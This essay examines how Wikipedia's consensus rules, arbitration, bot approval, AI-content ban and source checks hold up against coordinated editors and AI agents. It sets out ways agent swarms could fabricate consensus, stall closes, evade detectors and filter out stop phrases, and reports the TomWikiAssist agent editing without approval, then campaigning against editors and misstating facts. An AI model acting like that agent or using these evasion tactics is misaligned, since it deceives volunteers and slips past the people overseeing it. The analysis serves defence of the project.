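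An experienced editor who took no part may then close the discussion by writing down what the participants agreed on. Closers aren't supposed to decide the question themselves, which editors call a "supervote". Wikipedia's essay *Advice on closing discussions* explains how to weigh the comments. An argument based on Wikipedia's policies counts for more than one based on taste. A comment that only agrees with an earlier one adds little, and repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. Numbers still matter when policy allows more than one reasonable answer. As a very rough guide, support between 30% and 70% tends to mean there is no consensus.

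When a discussion ends without consensus, the article usually keeps the wording it had before the dispute, and a page proposed for deletion stays up. (Disputed claims about living people are often removed instead.) So a group that likes the current text can usually keep it just by preventing a consensus.

The rule against canvassing lets editors announce a discussion if they do so neutrally. Closers give little or no weight to canvassed editors and meatpuppets. If a closer can't tell how much the recruiting changed the result, they may have to close the discussion without a decision.

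Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's banned co-founder, objects to the whole system of deciding by consensus. In *End decision-making by consensus*, he argues that Wikipedia has "twisted" the word "consensus" into its opposite, since the site can declare a consensus while people still disagree. His complaint about the word is fair, but if decisions required everyone's agreement, a single hostile account could block all of them.

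### A third of requests got no answer

Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues studied 7,316 requests for comment from the English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017, a dataset that Im (2018) published as *rfc.sql*. According to Campus Technology's *Predictive Model Identifies Wikipedia Arguments that Will Never Get Resolved* (2018), about 58% ended with a formal closing statement, and participants ended about 9% informally. The other third went stale, meaning the notice was removed without anyone resolving the question.

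The researchers also interviewed ten of the most frequent closers to find out why. MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* lists vague or biased opening questions, subjects too obscure to interest outsiders, and bickering that made the discussion too long to examine properly. Zhang said there were too few closers, especially for long and important discussions.

The researchers trained a program on these requests that could predict, with 75% accuracy, whether a discussion would go stale, based on its first week. Its more useful predictors included the length of the discussion and the experience of the participants. An operator of AI agents could easily worsen both by having new accounts write a lot.

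### A private mailing list

In September 2009, someone leaked the archive of a private mailing list whose members edited articles about Eastern Europe. The emails showed them asking each other for support in discussions and help with reverts. A group like this can get around the three-revert rule by dividing the reverts among its members, just as one person can by using several accounts. CheckUser would have been little help, because the members were different people on different computers.

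The Arbitration Committee took the case and closed it that December. It banned some members of the list from the site for a time and others from the subject. Members complained that the committee was relying on stolen private mail. The objection was serious because accepting such evidence gives people a reason to break into each other's accounts. But much of what the emails revealed would have been very hard to prove from the edits alone, which looked like the work of people who happened to agree.

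### The administrators who took over Croatian Wikipedia

The mailing list's members still had to answer to administrators and arbitrators outside their group, but on the Croatian Wikipedia the administrators were the organized group. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small far-right group controlled that edition from at least 2011 until 2020. Croatia's fascist regime murdered Serbs, Jews and Roma at the Jasenovac concentration camp during the Second World War, but between 2017 and 2020 the edition's article on Jasenovac described it as a "collection and labor camp".

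The group agreed on its positions in private, partly on the chat services Discord and Telegram, and then presented them on the site as settled. Its members blocked critics and used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections. A volunteer with powers across Wikipedia's editions told the researchers that one leader had also installed two friendly CheckUsers. One of these CheckUsers later fabricated CheckUser data to defend against the accusations. A group that takes over an edition can therefore also control the people who would investigate it.

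Editors complained about the bias on Wikimedia's central site for years, and in 2018 the news outlet Balkan Insight reported on what had happened to the Jasenovac article. By 2020, mostly through volunteers' efforts, many of the administrators had lost their positions and the worst offenders had been banned. The Wikimedia Foundation did not publish its own assessment until 2021.

That assessment partly blamed the creation of separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions for what linguists often treat as one language. Kharazian and colleagues call this explanation incomplete, because the Serbian edition had the same origin and similar nationalist disputes, but no group took it over. The Serbian edition had clear rules for removing administrators, and only accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits could vote on them. On the Croatian edition, a policy on blocking was still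 a proposal in October 2022. The Serbian edition's editors were also politically mixed, about "50-50" between liberals and right-wingers according to one of them, so neither camp could easily present its own view as everyone's.

The comparison rests on 15 interviews, all in English, and two former administrators whom other editors accused of leading the takeover did not reply. AI agents might affect the same institution differently from people. A founder of the Serbian edition recalls an early plan to make anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and to let anyone who stayed for two months appoint others. With human editors, this brought in a variety of newcomers before any clique could form, but an operator could have taken over the site by keeping twenty agents active long enough to qualify.

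### The Arab–Israeli conflict case

In October 2024, the online magazine Pirate Wires reported that an advocacy group called Tech for Palestine had been organizing Wikipedia edits in a Discord channel. That December, the Arbitration Committee used evidence it had received privately to sanction editors for misconduct off the site.

A broader case about the subject closed on January 23, 2025. Administrators had referred it to the committee because the usual complaints process was not handling the problem. The committee banned eight editors, from both sides, from editing about the conflict. It acted mainly on their public behavior, such as edit warring and persistently one-sided editing, so it did not have to prove that they had a plan. It also created a restriction that allows an editor to make at most a third of their edits on this subject over any 30 days. Editors can stay within the limit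 by working on other subjects, which an AI agent could do by fixing typos in unrelated articles.

Some critics wanted much more. In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, accused at least 30 editors of working together to slant articles against Israel. Part of its evidence was that they communicated with each other far more than comparable editors did. The Wikimedia Foundation rejected the report's conclusions. Frequent contact is much weaker evidence of coordination than a chat log, because people who edit the same contested pages for years will talk to each other a lot even without a secret arrangement.

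### What fifty opinions are worth

An essay by Wikipedia editors on the wisdom of the crowd argues that the more people take part in a discussion, the more its result can be trusted. This is true only to the extent that their judgments are independent, and a formula shows how quickly the benefit disappears when they aren't.

Suppose that n people each estimate something, and that their errors have the same variance, σ². If the errors are independent, the variance of the average estimate is σ²/n, so it shrinks steadily as more people join. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. To find how many independent people would do equally well, set that equal to σ² divided by their number, which gives

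effective number of voices = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Participants | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.2 |

Fifty agents with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent voices. Adding 950 more would change almost nothing, because the effective number of voices can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Ten editors with a correlation of 0.1 would lose a head count to the fifty agents by 50 to 10, but they are equivalent to more than four times as many independent voices.

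The formula is for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to a discussion where people answer yes or no. The correlation r is between people's errors, not their answers. If fifty editors check a date in fifty good sources, they will all agree because the date is right. A closer can't calculate r from fifty matching comments without knowing how the participants reached their views.

Nobody seems to have measured r for AI agents in Wikipedia discussions, but it could be high for copies of one model even if they never communicate. Using different models may lower r less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

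A group of agents can also coordinate on purpose. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus by imitating how people behave in groups. The paper is a forecast and leaves open how much damage such swarms will do. Its concern is particularly relevant to Wikipedia because the site's decisions depend on what a group of strangers appears to believe.

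### When arguments are free

Wikipedia decides discussions by the arguments made rather than by the number of editors on each side. This rule works against simple repetition. If fifty agents repeat one argument, the editor who closes the discussion can read it once and ignore the other 49 copies.

But an operator can tell each agent to argue differently. One might cite the neutrality policy, another question a source, and a third propose a compromise that keeps the disputed sentence. Closers give more weight to detailed comments that cite policy and answer the other side's points. Until recently, such comments were a sign that someone had thought about the question, but an AI agent can now write them in seconds. The closing essay warns that one or two people who answer everybody may only have worn the others out. Fifty agents can divide the replies among themselves so that no single agent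 appears to be answering everybody.

The length alone could prevent a decision. If each of fifty agents writes a 300-word comment and ten replies of 100 words, the discussion grows by 65,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a closer would need more than four hours to read them, plus time to check sources. Long, tangled discussions between people already go unresolved. If this one does too, the old text will probably stay, which may be what the operator wanted.

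The rule also leaves some influence to the number of editors on each side. Suppose ten editors want to remove a claim and two want to keep it, so 83% support removal. If ten agents join the two, support falls to 45%, well inside the range where closers tend to find no consensus. If the closer counts the ten agents as one editor, support is still 77%. But the closer has to recognize that the agents should be counted together, which may be difficult if each has given a sensible reason of its own.

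### An experiment on Reddit

Agents might also persuade real editors, and a closer would have no reason to discount those editors' comments. The closest evidence comes from a University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Someone whose view changes can award a "delta" to the comment that changed it.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used language models to write more than a thousand comments and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to people. Some comments responded only to the post. For others, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their other writing on Reddit. In a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers reported that 18% of these personalized comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the ordinary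 AI comments and about 3% of people's comments. They also wrote that no user had voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments.

The human average includes plenty of hasty comments, so it isn't a demanding standard. People also go to that forum to have their minds changed, unlike most editors in the middle of a dispute. Still, the models were far weaker than today's. Guessing personal details also made little difference, which suggests an operator wouldn't need to know much about the editors they wanted to persuade.

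The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. The researchers had not asked the users for consent, but had told the model that the users had agreed to take part. The forum's rules also required people to disclose AI-written comments. Some of the accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers argued that the risk was small, that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong", and the university said that the researchers would not publish the results.

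The experiment depended on deception, because users who knew about the AI comments might have reacted differently. Even so, those users had come to talk to other people and were entitled to refuse to take part. Nobody should repeat the experiment on Wikipedia's editors without their agreement, so direct evidence of how well AI agents persuade them may stay scarce. Researchers could set up a copy of a talk page and tell volunteers that some participants may be AI, but the warning would probably make them harder to fool.

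### Closers from outside the dispute

An independent closer can still defeat some of these tactics, because closers can reduce an account's influence without proving who is behind it. Arbitrators decided in 2005 that Wikipedia may treat several accounts in a dispute as one person when it's uncertain whether they belong to one person or to several people with similar habits. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy also lets closers ignore new users in votes or give them less weight, especially when many of them express the same opinion.

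A closer could apply these rules to agents without knowing whether they have one operator or fifty. But the same rules would sometimes be unfair to people. A newcomer who asks a chatbot to tidy up their English may sound like the agents, yet be the only participant who has read the book in dispute. A closer should therefore look at what each comment adds. If fifty comments rely on the same two sources, the closer has only two sources to weigh, and should pay attention to a fifty-first comment that brings a new one.

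For very contentious questions, the essay on closing discussions recommends a panel, typically of three administrators. This protects against one closer's bias or carelessness, provided the three judge separately. If they all ask the same model to summarize the discussion, their judgments will be correlated, and they may all miss the same objection.

Closers need help with long discussions. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) presents Wikum, a tool that lets people summarize a thread in small pieces and then summarize the summaries. In a lab test, groups using Wikum finished all of their summaries, while none of the summaries written in a shared Google document were complete. A closer who doubts a Wikum summary can open it and read all the original comments, which makes Wikum safer than relying on a single paragraph from an AI system. Wikum wouldn't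 stop an operator from adding comments faster than people can summarize them, so the closer might also need to limit how much each participant may write.

### Evidence from outside Wikipedia

In all three cases, the outcome depended heavily on evidence or pressure from outside the ordinary discussions. Closers may not count an agreement made in a chat room as consensus, but arbitrators can use the chat as evidence of misconduct. Published research can also lead to arbitration. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2023) describes a case about the history of Jews in Poland during the Second World War, which the Arbitration Committee accepted in response to an academic article by the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein. The committee judged only how editors had behaved, not the history itself.

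Scholars and reporters are useful partly because a group that controls a discussion on Wikipedia doesn't control them. They may have their own biases, and a campaign can feed them misleading evidence, so the committee still has to check what they bring. They are also slow, as in the Croatian case, where Wikipedia was distorted for about ten years.

A single operator's agents can leave outside evidence too, in their instructions or their messages to each other. But if fifty strangers each ask the same model what to say in a Wikipedia dispute, there may be no plan or private channel to expose. A closer can still give their fifty similar comments about the weight of one, without accusing anyone.

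## Approval of bots, and the ban on AI-written articles

Most of the defenses described so far take effect only after an account has made a bad edit or joined a dispute, but bots are supposed to pass a check before they edit any article. According to Wikipedia's bot policy, this is because a bot can edit much faster than a person and each edit gets less scrutiny, so a faulty bot can do a lot of damage.

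### How a bot gets approved

Before running a bot on articles, such as a script that replaces dead links with archived copies, a volunteer has to post a public request. The request has to state exactly what the bot will do, and should link to discussions showing that other editors want the job done. The bot needs its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and its user page has to identify the operator's account. The operator doesn't have to give a legal name, but should be an editor in good standing with some experience of the kind of work the bot will do.

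Anyone can comment on the request, but the Bot Approvals Group decides. Its members are volunteers who know how to write and run bots, and they join after a week of public discussion. A member usually allows a short trial, during which the operator has to review the bot's edits and repair its mistakes. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), an archive of the policy's talk page, an editor says a typical trial is 50 or 100 edits. The group can then approve the task, refuse it or extend the trial.

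An approved bot gets a "bot" flag, which hides its edits from the normal view of recent changes so that they don't swamp the people looking for vandalism. The flag is a considerable privilege because fewer people will see what the bot does.

By custom, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. The editor who started the 2008 discussion had found a malfunctioning bot that made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, or about eight a minute, which is well under the limit.

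When a bot goes wrong, editors should first try its stop button, if it has one, and then talk to the operator. If there is no button or the matter is urgent, they can ask an administrator to block the bot. The operator has to answer complaints promptly and politely, and shouldn't use the bot's account to do it. The policy quotes an editor, Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving license. By this comparison, operators can get in trouble for running a bot without approval even if it works well, and having approval doesn't entitle them to do harm with it.

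### Narrow tasks and general agents

The link-repair bot is easy to judge because its task description specifies what a correct edit is. A reviewer can open 50 of its edits and check that each one replaced a dead link with a copy of the same page and changed nothing else. If the bot changes someone's date of birth, the reviewer can tell that something has gone wrong without looking up the date.

The policy deliberately keeps tasks narrow, and every new task needs approval. For example, an operator whose bot archives old discussions for one group of editors should ask again before using it on another group's pages. Unsupervised bots generally aren't allowed to correct spelling, because an odd spelling may belong to a quotation or a name, and no programmer can foresee every exception. Reverting vandalism also takes judgment, but ClueBot NG is allowed to do it unsupervised because editors accepted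 its false-positive rate.

A language model is much better than a script at telling a misspelling from a quotation, so an AI agent might correct spelling more safely than the bots the rule was written for. Agents with a general goal are harder to approve, because a reviewer can't say in advance which edits would fall outside it. "Improve the articles on AI safety" could cover adding a section, deleting one or starting a new article.

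Libera.Chat, a network of chat rooms, also requires permission for bots and takes a stricter view of agents. According to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), its staff assume that a language model may at any moment do anything its software allows. On that view, a reviewer should judge an agent by everything its account can do, whatever the operator says it is for.

A trial also gives less information about an agent than about a script. An agent that gets 2% of its edits wrong has about a 13% chance of completing a 100-edit trial without a mistake. At 20 edits a minute, it would then make 576 bad edits a day. A script with the same error rate could also pass by luck, but its mistakes usually have a common cause that the operator can fix, whereas an agent's mistakes may be unrelated.

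The operator can also replace the model behind an agent after the trial. Under the policy, operators may make small changes to a bot without asking but should discuss larger ones first. Switching models may take one line of code but could affect every edit the agent makes.

These problems are smaller if the operator's software limits what the agent can do. For example, an agent could choose the archived copy for a dead link, and a simple script could reject any edit that changes more than the link. Reviewers could then assess the agent almost as they would an ordinary bot.

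### The TomWikiAssist case

The agent TomWikiAssist wrote several articles in early March 2026 without approval. The Wikipedian describes the agent's article on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the distant future, as good enough to pass a casual review. But volunteers check every new article, and on March 6 they flagged this one because they recognized a language model's style.

The agent responded by disclosing on its user page that it was an AI. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude, using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own. It also wrote that it took responsibility for checking its facts and sources, although the bot policy makes the operator responsible for that.

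One editor then posted a stop phrase, a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude. Ilyas Lebleu blocked the account and a few days later asked what the agent was for. The agent answered at length and named its operator. (A blocked user can normally still write on their own talk page.) This put the editors in an awkward position, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another user's identity, and they couldn't tell from the answer whether the name was right.

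Someone posted the stop phrase again, and sources disagree about whether it ever worked. According to The Wikipedian, the agent fell silent after the first attempt but carried on after the second. An editor who checked the public history of the agent's code found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. But Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) and the agent's blog post, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), both report that the phrase had no effect. The agent's silence after the first attempt isn't strong evidence either way, since its account had just been blocked.

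A stop phrase is a weak safeguard because the operator can filter it out before the model reads it. Wikipedia's servers enforce a block, so the operator can't remove it by changing the agent's code.

The agent went on to accuse an editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and of harassment for posting the phrase. Because the block kept it off the page for such complaints, it asked uninvolved editors to file one on its behalf. An administrator then revoked its talk page access. It continued on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it warned other agents about the phrase.

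These posts aren't good evidence of what an agent does when left alone. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The posts are also unreliable on simple facts. The agent wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" when volunteers flagged it, but the account had started that week.

The agent and its operator, Jacobs, seem to agree that there was little supervision. In *The Interrogation*, the agent wrote that Jacobs had set a general direction, had not reviewed the edits before they went live, and learned of them the same way the editors did. Jacobs said he had thought important things were missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could do a decent job of adding them. He called the ban an overreaction. Applying for approval would have required him to show that other editors wanted those articles and then to check the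 first edits himself.

On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made machine-written edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from homes. Administrators also blocked it.

By then, editors had been debating for a month whether their rules covered AI agents. Some pointed to a rule on "bot-like editing", which lets administrators stop fast, careless editing without finding out whether a person or a program is responsible. Others replied that an agent can edit as slowly as a person, as TomWikiAssist had, according to The Wikipedian.

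Bots need approval however fast they edit, but their operators may not know that the rule applies to them. Libera.Chat received emails from several people who were running agents and seemed to think that its rules on bots didn't cover their software. If Wikipedia's bot policy said that it applies to AI agents at any speed, operators would no longer have that excuse.

### The guideline of March 20, 2026

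In 2023, English Wikipedia's editors thought a ban on AI-written text would be too harsh. Their first guideline on the subject took effect on November 24, 2025. It barred editors from using language models to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but left them free to add AI-written sections to existing articles.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models closed that gap on March 20, 2026. It prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, gives the vote as 40 to 2 in favor, while other reports say 44 to 2. The ban was not a response to TomWikiAssist, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, although the timing made the two easy to connect.

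The first exception lets editors use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. According to the guideline, a model can go further than asked and change the meaning of a sentence, so that the cited source no longer supports it. The exception originally allowed "refinements". By March 27, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it, editors had narrowed it to "basic copyedits".

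The second exception covers translating an article from another language edition. Wikipedia's page on such translations requires a citation for every claim that someone is likely to challenge. An editor can keep the raw translation on a personal page or as a draft while working on it, but must immediately label it as needing review by a person skilled in both languages. Errors in translations can be hard to spot. 404 Media has reported on AI translations that swapped one source for another or added sentences with no source.

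The German Wikipedia had already banned AI-written articles in February. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that almost two-thirds of participants voted for the ban, a much narrower margin than on the English Wikipedia. The German rules also allow machine translation and explicitly let editors use AI to find errors and do research.

The English guideline covers only article content, so it would not stop fifty agents from arguing on a talk page. The bot policy would stop them, because it requires approval for automated edits to any page other than test pages and the operator's own pages.

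### Was a ban the right rule?

Supporters of the ban argue that text from language models often breaks Wikipedia's content policies, particularly the requirement that readers be able to verify each claim in a published source. During the discussion, an editor called NicheSports objected to the alternative of allowing such text if editors check it first, arguing that most people think they check it well enough but almost nobody does.

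The ban was also meant to save work. A comment quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes editors as "overwhelmed" by reports to administrators about language models. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, said editors' past disagreements about AI had made an earlier guideline seem unlikely to last. Lebleu said opinion then shifted, and even the remaining optimists were starting to feel "genuine worry" (quoted in Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

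Other supporters care about who writes the encyclopedia as well as how accurate it is. Barkeep49, an experienced editor quoted by Reporters' Lab, said Wikipedians cared that people write their content, and hoped readers would come to see the advantages. This argument would still apply if models stopped making mistakes.

The most serious objection came from the editor GreenLipstickLesbian, who argued that the guideline gives people a reason to lie about using AI. Even editors who use a model carefully and check every sentence have a reason not to disclose it, and other editors lose a useful hint about which edits to examine. David Lovett, another veteran editor, thought the rule wasn't strict enough.

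Under the ban, an editor who finds machine-written text no longer has to show what is wrong with each paragraph before removing it. But someone still has to establish that a machine wrote it, and according to the guideline, some people write like language models. The guideline therefore requires more than stylistic evidence to justify sanctions. It also advises editors to consider whether the text meets the content policies, so in doubtful cases they still end up checking the sources.

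In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales says agents can't be trusted to edit directly but could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. A bad alert would waste a volunteer's time, but readers would never see it. An operator could even have an agent post alerts without approval, because the bot policy lets a bot edit its operator's own pages as long as it causes no disruption. Jacobs's agent could have used those pages to list topics that seemed to be missing from Wikipedia.

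### Recognizing machine-written text

In 2023, volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, which finds and removes bad machine-written content. Its members compiled a public list called "Signs of AI writing". Some of the signs are close to proof, such as a sentence left over from a chatbot conversation ("Here is your Wikipedia article on") or a citation to a book that doesn't exist. Others, such as promotional words like "breathtaking" and heavy use of dashes, are weaker evidence because plenty of people write that way too.

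In August 2025, editors agreed that administrators could quickly delete articles with obvious signs of AI writing. Deletion otherwise often takes a week of discussion, during which the article stays up. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that generating bogus content quickly is a problem if nobody can delete it just as quickly. Lebleu called the measure a "band-aid" because less obvious cases still need a discussion.

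Software now checks for some of the signs too. Since December 2025, an edit filter has checked for possible AI-written text, and since September 2026, another has checked for citations that may have come from a chatbot. Also in September, the English Wikipedia's visual editor began to warn people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot, and the other language editions got the warning in October. An agent that submits its edits through Wikipedia's programming interface would never see this warning.

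People can also use a public list of signs to learn what to hide. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, an add-on that gives Anthropic's coding assistant the volunteers' list with instructions to avoid those patterns. Volunteers could keep new signs secret, but then newcomers couldn't learn to spot them, and an editor accused of using AI couldn't check the evidence. The list still helps volunteers catch people who don't try to hide their use of AI. Signs unrelated to style, such as a citation to a book that doesn't exist, would still work against people who use such a tool.

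### How well detectors do

Programs that detect machine-written text look for statistical patterns that people may not notice. *TSM-Bench* tested 12 of them on the tasks for which editors actually use language models, with 152,910 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The human-written texts came from Wikipedia. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced the others by doing the same tasks, such as continuing a person's paragraph with the help of retrieved sources or rewriting a biased sentence in neutral language. Each detector then classified texts as written by a person or by a model.

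Four ready-made detectors were right more than 93% of the time on articles that GPT-4o wrote when simply asked for a Wikipedia article on a subject. On more realistic tasks, they were right between 47% and 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The researchers also trained two detectors on examples of each job. The table compares their average accuracy in English with that of the best of seven methods without this training.

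| What the model did | Trained detectors | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the first paragraph of a section | 86.8% | 75.6% |
| Continued a person's paragraph | 85.3% | 61.8% |
| Summarized an article for its introduction | 90.9% | 75.8% |
| Made a biased paragraph neutral | 79.7% | 73.8% |
| Made a biased sentence neutral | 64.0% | 64.2% |

Training helped a lot except on single sentences, which contain little evidence. The guideline is also hardest to apply to a rewritten sentence, because it lets editors use a model for basic copyediting but not for rewriting. Even a perfect detector couldn't determine whether the model had fixed the sentence's grammar or changed its meaning.

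Results also depended on the training examples. A detector trained on articles generated from bare requests scored at most 73.3% on the realistic English texts because it relied on superficial clues, such as the symbols that mark section headings. A detector trained on the realistic texts averaged 89.7% across both kinds. Training on one editing task carried over poorly to others, so the researchers recommend training on a mixture.

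Half the texts in these tests were machine-written. Where the real share is lower, more of the flags would be wrong, as with the sockpuppet detector. If only 50 of 1,000 new passages were machine-written and a detector was wrong about 10% of each kind, it would flag 45 of those 50 and also 95 passages written by people, which would be a bad basis for blocking anyone. The six models in the test are also well behind the current ones, and an operator trying to avoid detection could have an agent revise its text until a public detector no longer flagged it.

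Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much of Wikipedia is now machine-written. The estimate of about 5% of new English articles covers only August 2024, before either guideline existed and before AI agents could do much editing by themselves.

### Operators who don't ask

Approval works for operators who apply for it. They describe the task, watch the trial and answer complaints, and they want to keep their standing among other editors. An operator who doesn't apply avoids all of this, and the process gives volunteers no way to find that operator's agent. Even a large AI company's agents can turn up without permission. In October 2026, Willison (2026) noted the discovery of "rogue" activity by OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites.

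Once volunteers find an unapproved agent, the rule lets any administrator block it without a warning, a discussion or proof that its edits were bad. In TomWikiAssist's case, editors didn't have to settle whether the article on Long Bets was accurate, or whether the agent or Jacobs had chosen the subject. Without the rule, they would have had to check each article's claims against its sources before they could act.

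The policy recommends a "soft" block for accounts suspected of running unapproved bots, which stops the account from editing but lets its owner create another. That is reasonable for a hobbyist who didn't know the rules, but it would barely delay someone running a hundred agents. The Bot Approvals Group can withdraw a bot's approval, but it has no authority over the person who runs it. To keep that person off the site, editors have to use the ordinary procedures for misconduct, and they can only enforce a ban if they recognize the person's new accounts.

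Wikipedia could give operators of AI agents more reason to apply for approval. At present, an operator who applies to run a general-purpose agent will probably be refused, while one who runs an agent without applying may go unnoticed for months. If the Bot Approvals Group offered quick trials for narrow jobs, such as suggesting sources on talk pages, more well-meaning operators might apply, and volunteers would have fewer undeclared agents to look for. Approved agents shouldn't automatically get the flag that hides a bot's edits, though. The flag suits a script that does the same thing on every page, but people need to see what an agent does after its trial.

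## Checking claims against sources

An editor who suspects that a machine wrote a paragraph can check its sources without determining who wrote it. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a citation for every quotation and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must be published and reliable, and must contain the information explicitly. Whoever adds or restores the text must provide the citation. If ten accounts put back an uncited sentence, an editor who objects doesn't have to prove that the sentence is false or that the accounts belong to one person.

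### The rule in practice

An editor who finds an uncited claim can remove it or tag it "citation needed". *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that over 604,000 pages had at least one of these tags in June 2025. Editors are supposed to remove uncited contentious claims about living people immediately. If a claim has a citation but the source doesn't support it, editors can remove the claim or tag it "failed verification".

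The rule is weaker once a sentence has any citation. If an editor has given a source that they believe in good faith to be enough, anyone who wants the text removed has to explain what is wrong with it. A bad citation therefore moves the work from the person who wrote the sentence to the person who doubts it. Under the policy, editors also shouldn't reject a source because it is expensive or hard to find. This is fair to people who cite old books, but someone who doubts the claim may need a library to check it.

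Editors judge sources mainly by their reputation for checking facts, so personal websites and content farms rarely count. A public list, started in 2018, records editors' verdicts on the sources they often discuss. Ratings range from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated", which means editors should almost never use the source. The Daily Mail was the first source to be deprecated, in 2017. CNET, a technology site, lost its good rating in 2023 after it published AI-written articles full of errors.

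A separate blacklist is mostly for spam. According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, the software refuses any edit that links to a blacklisted site, but people can still link to deprecated ones. The ratings seem to matter. European Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors of the English Wikipedia removed most references to two such outlets after banning them in December 2019. Other language editions make their own decisions, and the Russian one still had 136 articles that cited these outlets or two similar ones. A newly created site has no rating, because Wikipedia's list of perennial sources covers only those that editors have discussed repeatedly.

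### What Wiki Education found

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings new editors to Wikipedia, many of them university students, has done the most detailed check of AI-written articles against their citations. It brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). In 2025, its chief technology officer ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, none of them created before ChatGPT launched. About half the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

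Wiki Education expected invented references but found them in only 7% of the articles. More than two-thirds failed verification because plausible sentences cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Wiki Education concluded that verifying such articles would take its staff far longer than researching and writing them would have.

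The staff did not review the unflagged articles the same way, and people's citations fail too. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), a study of 1,500 biographies, found that the accessible sources did not support a sizable fraction of the claims that cited them. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a researcher checked 51 claims that newcomers had added in December 2025. The source fully supported about 30% of them, partly supported 25% and did not support another 25%. The rest cited pages that wouldn't open or weren't in English. Some of those newcomers may also have used AI. Even so, the share of unsupported claims was much smaller than in the flagged articles.

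The students' chatbots are also out of date. Many probably wrote from memory and then attached a plausible source, while an AI agent can open the source first. That helps, but *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a test in which about 30% of statements by GPT-4o, an earlier model, weren't supported by their sources even when it could search the web. Nobody seems to have repeated Wiki Education's review on articles written by the agents of late 2026.

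### Seconds to write, minutes to check

A language model can write a sentence and its footnote in a few seconds. Someone checking it has to get the source and look for the supporting passage. They can stop once they find it, but if it isn't there, they have to read enough to be sure. Most sentences also contain several facts. The Wikimedia researcher counted an average of 4.5 per claim. One claim, for example, included the facts that the band Soundgarden signed with A&M Records, that this was in 1989, that A&M is a major label, and that few grunge bands had signed to one before.

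If an article has 30 cited sentences and each takes five minutes to check, checking the whole article takes two and a half hours. An agent that posts 100 such articles in a day creates 250 hours of work for reviewers. A reviewer could check three sentences picked at random and reject the article if the source for any of them doesn't support it. That takes 15 minutes, and it is more likely to catch a bad article when more of its sentences are unsupported.

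| Unsupported sentences, out of 30 | Chance that checking three finds one |
|---|---|
| 21 | 98% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 1 | 10% |

A spot check would catch nearly all articles like the ones Wiki Education reviewed. It would usually miss a single false sentence that an operator hid among 29 sound ones. A reviewer would have to check 27 of the 30 sentences to have a 90% chance of finding the false one.

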